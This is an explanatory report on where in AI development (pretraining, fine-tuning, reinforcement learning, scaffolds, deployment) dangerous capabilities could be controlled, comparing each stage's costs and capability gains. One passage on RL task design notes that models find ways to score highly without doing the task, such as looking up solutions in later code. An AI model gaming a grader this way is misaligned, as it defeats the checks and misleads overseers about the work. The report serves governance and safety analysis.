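# Pretraining or post-training: where AI capabilities can best be controlled

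## What are the stages of building an AI system, and what makes one a chokepoint?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. The first stage of building one is pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the weights over weeks or months, using a very large body of text, until the program predicts text well. In post-training, the computer adjusts them further, using smaller and more carefully chosen material, until the program can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Developers then add software and tools, and deploy the result on servers where customers can use it.

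Each stage needs different resources, so a government or company that wants to keep a dangerous capability (such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen) out of the wrong hands can intervene at several points. A stage is a chokepoint if few actors can complete it without a resource that others can monitor or withhold. For years pretraining looked like the obvious chokepoint. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it used 90 to 99 percent of all training compute (computing power) when European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Writing with Google DeepMind staff in 2025, Epoch AI also warned that the compute used for later training was growing much faster.

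### From raw text to a working agent

The leading companies publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, which makes its model Olmo 3 a convenient example. Even the larger version of Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, is small by current standards, and the proportions between its stages may differ from those of frontier models.

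Pretraining came first, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The team cleaned about nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code, drew a mix of 5.9 trillion from them, and trained the larger model on 5.5 trillion. At each step the model predicted the next token, and the training software adjusted the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This took nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter rounds followed, the first on high-quality mathematics, code and question-answering, the second on long documents, and the whole phase took about 47 days. The result was a base model of 32 billion weights, which at two bytes each make a file of about 64 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a USB stick.

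The next step, fine-tuning, took days rather than the weeks needed for pretraining, and used much more selective data. The team trained the base model on examples with a long chain of reasoning before the answer, trying four settings in parallel on 256 chips each for 36 hours. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Other models had generated much of this material, which also took computing power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer for generating and filtering post-training data, though on weaker processors than the H100. Fine-tuning produces a new version of the weights and a dataset that anyone who obtains it can use on another model.

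In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating them took 87 percent of the energy used in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, so this stage uses chips mostly to run the model rather than to update its weights. The first RL run lasted about five days. The team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model. Besides the weights, RL leaves the developer with a set of training tasks, the programs that check the answers, and the code that runs them.

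Pretraining used far more compute than the later stages in the final runs. Morrison and colleagues put the shared base, including the first round of fine-tuning, at 1.12 million chip-hours and the later training of the reasoning model at about 97,000. But experiments, failed runs and tests of alternatives took 82 percent of the 8.34 million chip-hours used for the Olmo 3 family, excluding data generation, and more than 91 percent in every post-training stage. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory of post-training, especially RL, is less developed, so the team had to find good settings by trial and error. This work requires skilled staff (the Olmo 3 report has more than sixty authors). The result is largely a recipe that is expensive to discover but can be written down in a few pages.

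A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, or harness, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes as the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that support the model's interaction with an environment. This stage takes programmers' time and some computing power for testing, and it produces ordinary software. Small changes to the scaffold can affect performance. In the same paper, adding one instruction that encouraged the agent to stop and report difficulties raised the average score on a set of interactive puzzles by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, but it made no consistent difference on a test of command-line work.

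The order of the stages is looser than this account suggests. Olmo's pretraining data already contained instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) presents a framework of about 3,500 lines for running RL inside the same scaffold that the agent will use once deployed. Different teams can also carry out different stages. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) took Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights its Chinese developer had released, and fine-tuned it into an agent on up to 100,000 recorded task attempts, without doing any pretraining of its own. The project was short of chips for RL, which it tried only on a model a quarter of the size.

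The last stage is deployment, which produces a running service. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but that serving the public takes thousands, and that most AI computing power goes into running models, not training them. As long as the weights stay on the operator's servers, the operator can see requests, refuse customers and withdraw the model.

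### Elicitation, and why the word is in dispute

Elicitation means getting a model to show as much of a capability as it can, whether by post-training, prompts, tools, scaffolds or more computing power at the time of use. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, defines it as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that someone could likely attain. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that developers increasingly ask a narrower question, which is what an actor with given resources could elicit from the model in a given time. This question is more useful for designing controls because it ties the capability to a particular adversary.

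The word "elicitation" suggests that the capability was in the model all along. Nathan Lambert, an Olmo 3 author, defends that view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares post-training to the work Formula 1 teams do during a season. Teams start with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving aerodynamics and systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than from changing chassis. Lambert's team once raised a small model's average score from 35 to 48 by redoing post-training while keeping most of pretraining the same. The stronger evidence is that RL on a few thousand mathematics problems gives better results than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. Lambert grants that post-training can also teach, and that it is hard to know when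 a skill is entirely new.

Researchers have tried to settle whether RL gives a model new reasoning abilities by using pass@k, a measure that counts a success if any of the model's k answers is right. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found that RL-trained models score higher when k is small but that base models often catch up when k is large. They concluded that the base model already contained all the reasoning paths. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RL on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Zhang and colleagues got both results in one controlled set-up. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL improved pass@128 by up to 42 percent on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but there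 was no gain when pretraining already covered the tasks or when they were too far beyond it.

A little mathematics shows why the starting point matters so much. RL for language models usually includes a penalty for straying from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that the best solution under such a penalty gives two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, the relative odds

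$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is a response's probability in the base model, $q$ its probability after training, $R$ the score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a correct solution a thousand times less often than a wrong one. The correct solution overtakes once its advantage in score exceeds about $6.9\beta$, the natural logarithm of 1,000 being 6.9. Training can thus turn a rare behaviour into a common one quite suddenly. If the base probability is practically zero, however, no realistic reward closes the gap. Li and Liu reserve "elicitation" for reweighting what a model can already produce within a practical budget, and speak of "creation" when training enlarges that set. The method alone does not decide which has happened: fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can bring in behaviour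 that the weaker model would never have found.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) takes this furthest, arguing that the answer depends on the state of the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions when sampled repeatedly, RL amplifies them. If it has every component skill but cannot combine them, RL may or may not succeed. If it lacks some of the component skills, it needs to be taught those first. In Qu's experiments, models that performed each step reliably still failed to improve if they never found a complete solution during training, and a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough for RL to start working. The experiments used small models and synthetic tasks, so the results are only suggestive for large models, but they reconcile most of the conflicting findings.

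The dispute affects where to put controls. If a base model already has a dangerous latent skill, anyone with its weights has most of what they need to use that skill. If the skill must be taught, withholding the data and demonstrations that would teach it is another possible control.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for controlling one particular input, compute. They argue that compute matters a great deal for capability, and that governing it is feasible because it has four properties. It is detectable, because a large cluster draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access. It is quantifiable in chips and operations per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips,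 and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The paper also rates other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

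Weights and software make poor chokepoints because they are information. While one actor is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, but any number of people can use the same file at once, and copying it costs nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The "medium" rating for the excludability of a trained model seems to average two very different situations, since a developer can exclude almost anyone from weights on its own servers but almost no one from weights that are circulating online.

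One can derive four tests for any stage of development from this argument: cost, capability added, excludability and leak risk. Cost matters because detectability and quantifiability are largely by-products of scale. A run that occupies a thousand chips for weeks shows up in power bills and purchase orders, while a scaffold written on a laptop does not. Capability added corresponds to the claim that compute matters, since there is little point in guarding a stage that contributes nothing. Excludability comes directly from the argument, and supplier concentration is one of its main causes. Leak risk is a separate test because a rival who cannot carry out a stage may still obtain what it produced. Pretraining does well on cost and excludability, but its output can leak because it is a file of a few dozen gigabytes, or more for a larger model. Scaffolds lack even an initial barrier, and Goemans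 and colleagues note that a recipe, once known, "proliferates freely".

Sastry and colleagues think regulators can't address the worst risks by policing only harmful use and ignoring development. Individual copies of a model run on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find them all, and a single use can do disproportionate harm, as when a model helps design a pathogen and the design then spreads. They also concede that control through compute has limits, because small specialised models may be dangerous and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Goemans and colleagues raise a related concern about capability gains from scaffolds and extra computing at the time of use. They take seriously the objection that the base model still limits these gains and that the most impressive demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. They reply that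 more actors can reach dangerous results as the generally accessible level of capability rises, even if frontier models still determine the maximum capability.

### Three aims that pull apart

A control may be meant to slow frontier AI development, stop capabilities from spreading to rivals, or stop misuse by small groups. A stage that suits one of these aims may be useless for another.

Slowing frontier AI development means constraining a few very rich developers that already have the staff and training methods they need, so chips are the natural thing to restrict. But a limit on the size of any one training run would miss most of the computing these developers do. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute at three major AI companies.

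Rivals, whether states or large firms, can hire experts and read published methods. But they may lack chips, which is why the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Rivals also have the motive and the means to steal weights, so for this aim, securing the finished model matters about as much as controlling the hardware.

Small groups, by contrast, depend on someone else's pretrained model, which they must find in circulation, steal, or reach through a developer's service. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes one such group, a non-state attacker with roughly ten experienced professionals, several months, and up to a million euros for one operation. Pretraining even a model of Olmo's size would cost more than that entire budget, while the later training of the reasoning model would cost a fraction of it at the same chip rental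 prices.

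## What does each stage cost?

Developers rarely publish what they paid to train a model. Some publish its size and how much text they trained it on, which is enough to estimate roughly how much computation the training took. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

### Pretraining

Pretraining takes about $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of weights (parameters) and $D$ is the number of tokens. Running the model forward on one token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, because the chip multiplies an input by the weight and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about another 4 FLOP per weight. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ counts only those weights.

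To convert FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the chip's maximum in FLOP per second, utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The H100 and its Chinese-market version, the H800, both have this peak speed.

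Olmo 3 offers a test of the method. With 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.06 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 25 percent utilisation, one chip performs about $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 1.19 million chip-hours, or $2.4 million at $2 an hour. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from $1.3 million to $5.9 million. The estimate is usefully close to the 1.05 million chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues measured, which comes to $2.1 million at the same price and implies utilisation of about 28 percent.

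Costs vary enormously with scale, because a bigger model is usually trained on more text as well. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies the same rule to a model with 4 billion weights trained on 320 billion tokens and gets about $26,000. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP including its later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it cost around $500 million. The formula gives a higher figure for a run of that size, at least $600 million, probably because it uses rental prices and xAI owns its chips.

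Frontier models don't all need that much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that this total includes RL. A commenter there points out that, since Kaplan said only "most", the largest models may have used more. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's cost per operation, and $120 million to $560 million by the formula. Smaller commercial models cost even less. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

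### Why the cost of RL depends on what one counts

The compute for RL is harder to estimate because the model generates its own training data. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, scoring them, and updating the model. Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program checks the answer, but it can take a noticeable share when another model scores the attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* counts 2 FLOP per weight for each token the model writes, plus 2 more if the attempt is compared with a frozen copy of the model. Learning from the token takes 6 FLOP per weight, as in pretraining.

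Olmo's RL run used roughly half a percent of pretraining's FLOP but about 9 percent of its chip-hours. The reasoning model learned from about 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts, which at 8 FLOP per weight per token comes to roughly $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the run took 95,900 chip-hours. Counting discarded attempts would narrow the gap a little, but most of it comes from poor utilisation. A model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and Morrison and colleagues found that the chips doing the updating were idle about 75 percent of the time while they waited for new attempts. Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming lower utilisation for RL, 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Utilisation in Olmo's run was between 1 and 2 percent.

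The ratio of RL to pretraining can therefore be many times smaller in FLOP than in dollars. Published figures mix the two units, often with no indication of which is used, so the history below is only approximate.

### From one percent to parity, at least in one case

In 2023, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of post-training techniques. Teaching a model to look up answers with a web browser took about 0.01 percent of the pretraining cost. Training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions took about 0.3 percent. The most expensive technique in the survey, further training on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text, took about 10 percent.

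Epoch AI dates the change to around September 2024, when developers worked out how to produce reasoning models by using much more compute for RL. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by applying only RL to its base model DeepSeek-V3. Miststack's *RL Environments* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for this phase, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, which the Olmo figures make doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The RL took almost a fifth as much.

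Half a year later, in July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch AI cites one estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL goes from 1 percent of pretraining compute to parity in eight months, which roughly matches Grok 4's timing. The trend could not last, because once RL is half of total training compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by more than five.

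Other developers were slower to scale up post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used under 5 percent of its pretraining compute at launch, and that Alibaba's Qwen team was still at around 5 percent in January 2026. In the Olmo 3 project, RL took 17 percent of all chip-hours, including experiments, but about 8 percent of chip-hours in the final runs.

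Newer figures from the frontier are scarce. Anthropic's disclosure covers all of a model's training together and does not give the split. Experiments on very small models provide some evidence about what the split should be. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for a fixed budget, the best share for RL rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Many nearby splits did almost as well, and nobody knows whether the trend continues up to commercial models, which are several orders of magnitude larger. Still, the result suggests that developers who spend 5 percent on RL have reason to spend more.

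A ratio for a single model can also be misleading, because developers reuse base models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so it paid for that model's pretraining once and for post-training several times.

### Final runs, research, and the price of catching up

The cost of a final run is also a poor guide to what a developer had to spend to develop the model. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each developer released about a quarter later, then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

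| | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research, and models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

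If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a company that learns this from someone else can save most of it. At OpenAI's ratio, a follower that ran no experiments and made no mistakes would pay about a tenth of the original price, though no real follower manages that. Denain and Wu reason that lagging companies should still devote a larger share of their compute to final runs, since they can pick up ideas from publications and rumours or train on a leader's outputs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would also fall to about 12 percent without its video models. With only three companies and wide error bars, the data are too limited to confirm or rule out the prediction.

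The absolute sums are more informative than the ratios. On these figures, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $30 million on final runs, and their total research compute bills were 23 to 35 times smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. That average covers richer developers than these two, so it doesn't show that $200 million a year is enough to stay four months behind the frontier, but following the frontier does appear to cost far less than leading it.

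Leading the field has become very expensive. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025 and $19 billion in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's filing for its stock market listing, which shows a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. At the prices above, one run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost 1 to 6 percent of that half-year's bill.

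### Tasks, experts and failed experiments

FLOP counts don't include the cost of creating RL tasks and environments. For each task, someone has to write a prompt and a grader that scores the result. Often they also have to build an environment, a simulated setting for the model to act in, such as a code repository with failing tests or an imitation of a travel website. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories about this market. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though very complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Sellers charge four to five times more for exclusive rights.

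Much of the price is for quality control. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as looking up the solution in a later version of the code, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because the model learns nothing from RL if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Buyers therefore want tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one researcher suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Environments last longer than tasks, but a developer whose models keep improving has to keep buying.

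Bad tasks also waste compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that an attempt averaging 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 at the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, $15 per million tokens. If the model makes 64 attempts at a task and the developer returns to it five times, the task uses $480 of compute. Mechanize expected this amount to rise about fivefold within a year, and Barber and Denain quote its estimate of $2,400 per task. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories to buy expensive ones. Its basic point is still sound, because a $200 task with a faulty grader can waste more than $200 of compute.

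Software is the exception, because developers can produce coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that filtered 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub down to 21,336 usable tasks and used a language model to write the installation instructions. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Buying those tasks at the market prices above would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Few other fields have a public archive of problems with tests attached, so in most of them developers have to pay specialists.

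Human expertise is expensive. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, a company that supplies such specialists, at close to $1 billion. Miststack cites Nathan Lambert, the Olmo author, who estimates that Meta's post-training cost under $1 million for the first LLaMA model in 2023, $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, with a team of about 200. Compute still costs more. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, which is a small fraction of what a frontier developer now pays for chips.

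Compute bills include failed and exploratory runs, but the finished model's FLOP count does not. For Olmo 3, these runs made up most of the RL bill. At $2 an hour, the final RL runs for the whole model family cost about $230,000, while the entire RL effort cost about $2.8 million. Everything the team did on pretraining cost $8.1 million. Someone who copies the published recipe would pay closer to $230,000 for RL.

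### Scaffolds and running costs

A scaffold needs no training compute. Davidson and colleagues list several with a one-time compute cost of zero, though their estimates exclude labour. Two engineers working for three months might cost a company on the order of $100,000 in salaries, but developers can also start from an existing free scaffold.

These methods cost money each time someone uses them. In the 2023 survey, an agent scaffold that searched through many possible solutions used about 80 times as much compute as a direct answer, and a method that explored a tree of possible thoughts used about 100 times as much. The dollar amounts are still small. At $15 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs less than a cent, and 80 times that is 60 cents. Mechanize's figures for software agents are similar. A task from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, took about 20,000 tokens, or 30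 cents, and the newer, longer tasks cost about $1.50.

A single use of a model takes far less compute than training it. Pretraining takes about $6ND$ FLOP and generating a token takes about $2N$, so a model has to generate $3D$ tokens before running it has used as much compute as pretraining it. For Olmo that is 16.5 trillion tokens, or 165 million agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each. A company with millions of customers generates that many tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running its models for customers in 2025, against $4.1 billion on research compute. A small group with one purpose will never generate that many, and it can reduce its bill by waiting, since the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

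### Adapting a finished model

Most of the costs above come from making a model good at everything, and from doing it first. Someone who already has a capable model and wants to add one skill pays far less. Instruction fine-tuning of the larger Olmo model, on about 1.7 billion tokens, took 647 chip-hours, or about $1,300 at $2 per chip-hour. All the post-training specific to its ordinary chat version, including RL, took 7,128 chip-hours, or about $14,000. The long RL run for the reasoning model cost about $190,000. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which supplies RL software, gave a fairly similar estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a meaningful RL run at a start-up. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have post-trained competitive models for their own products without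 a frontier laboratory's budget.

For a narrow task, then, compute may not be the main expense. Five hundred RL tasks at $2,000 each cost $1 million, several times the cost of Olmo's RL run. How much someone adapting a model must spend on tasks depends on the skill. A program can check whether an attempted cyberattack on a test machine worked, so such tasks are fairly cheap to produce in quantity. Checking a laboratory procedure in biology takes an expert or a real experiment, and better chips don't make either much cheaper.

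The table below prices Olmo 3's stages from Morrison and colleagues' chip-hours, at $2 each, next to figures for commercial developers.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Commercial developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, final run | $2.1 million | Roughly $100 million to $560 million for $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | $1,300 (instructions) to $36,000 (reasoning, two runs) | Typically under 1% of pretraining in 2023 (Davidson and colleagues) |
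| RL, final run | $11,000 (chat) to $190,000 (reasoning) | From hundreds of thousands of dollars at a start-up to about $250 million for Grok 4, if RL was half its cost |
| RL tasks and environments | No published price | $200 to $2,000 per task; $20,000 to $300,000 per replica of a website or product (Barber and Denain) |
| Experiments and failed runs | $13.7 million for the whole Olmo 3 family | Most of the 77% to 90% of research compute spending outside final runs (Denain and Wu) |
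| Scaffold | No training compute | Programmers' time, perhaps $100,000 |
| Running the model | About $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token | $0.30 to $1.50 per software task at Grok 4's 2025 price; billions of dollars a year to serve the public |

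## How much capability does training after pretraining add?

Post-training is cheap for anyone who already has a capable model, so its importance depends on how much capability it adds. Techniques are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

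### Converting a score into compute

The calculation starts with a model that took compute $C$ to train and its score on some benchmark. The researcher applies the technique, records the new score, and then estimates $C'$, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match it. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP scores 40 percent, and fine-tuning raises this to 55 percent. Suppose also that untuned models of the same family gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An untuned model would then need $10^{15/20} \approx 5.6$ times as much training compute to gain the same 15 points, so $C'$ is $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the CEG is 5.6. If the fine-tuning took 1 percent of $C$, or $10^{22}$ FLOP, the same improvement without it would have required another $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 460 times as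 much.

The CEG depends heavily on how much extra pretraining helps on the chosen benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same 15-point improvement would have a CEG of 1,000. A very high CEG can therefore mean that the technique is powerful, or just that extra pretraining does little for that benchmark.

Davidson and colleagues seldom had enough data to draw a full curve, so they mostly looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG. One example is Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its base model took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its CEG on those tests is above 20.

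### The 2023 survey

Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. The table lists the ones that mainly involve further training. Prompts, scaffolds and methods for choosing among many answers also produced large gains, but they work mostly by using more compute when the model is run.

| Technique | Training | CEG | Compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
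| InstructGPT | Human demonstrations, then RL on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on a few language tests; none on many others | 0.3% |
| Minerva | Carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text | Over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests | 10% |
| Orca | Detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Self-written puzzles | The model's own coding solutions, if they ran correctly | Over 22 | 0.04% |
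| Toolformer | Examples of tool use | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none in translation | 0.1% |
| WebGPT | Human demonstrations of web browsing | About 13 | 0.01% |

The largest estimates are the least reliable. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from multiplying the gains from two steps. Fine-tuning helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and RL then helped more than making it 130 times larger. But human raters judged the results, and the RL had optimised for human ratings. Minerva's lower bound comes from a model with 8 billion weights that beat one with 540 billion. Fitting a curve instead gives a CEG of 1,700 on the hardest mathematics test, but Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted values implausibly high.

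The survey has other limits. It included no new experiments and relied on papers whose researchers had chosen which benchmarks to report. Some comparisons involved large models trained on too little text for their size, which made them easier to beat and inflated the CEG. The models were small or old by present standards. The largest model in the self-written puzzle experiment had 2.7 billion weights and got 100 attempts at each problem. Nobody knew whether the gains would grow or shrink with scale, or how much they would add up when developers combined several techniques. Eli and Joel, who tried to extend the survey into a forecast for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments.

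Despite these objections, the estimates still give a rough order of magnitude. On particular tasks, training that took at most a tenth of the pretraining compute, and usually far less, improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in pretraining compute would, and sometimes more. Davidson and colleagues infer that any test of a model's dangerous capabilities gives only a lower bound, since somebody may improve the model later, and they recommend a safety buffer. Eli and Joel make the same point about leaked or openly released models, whose developers can no longer respond if someone improves them.

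### Reasoning models

RL on checkable problems has produced gains about as large as many of those in the survey, but probably across a wider range of tasks. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 50 percent on MATH Level 5, which has high-school competition problems. Its probable successor o1, set to think for a long time, scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same amount for extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

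Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such results into CEGs. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute would have matched o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, it would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimated CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. At the high end, the equivalent pretraining run couldn't be carried out, because there isn't enough text in the world. For some skills, then, post-training may be the only practical way to reach a given score.

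A reasoning model also writes much more before it answers, so only part of the tenfold gain comes from training. The two effects could be roughly separated in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users could switch its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI compared both modes with the previous model and attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold for each. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

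About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. Models improved little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, and most at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Most benchmarks also have checkable answers, so the average probably overstates how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

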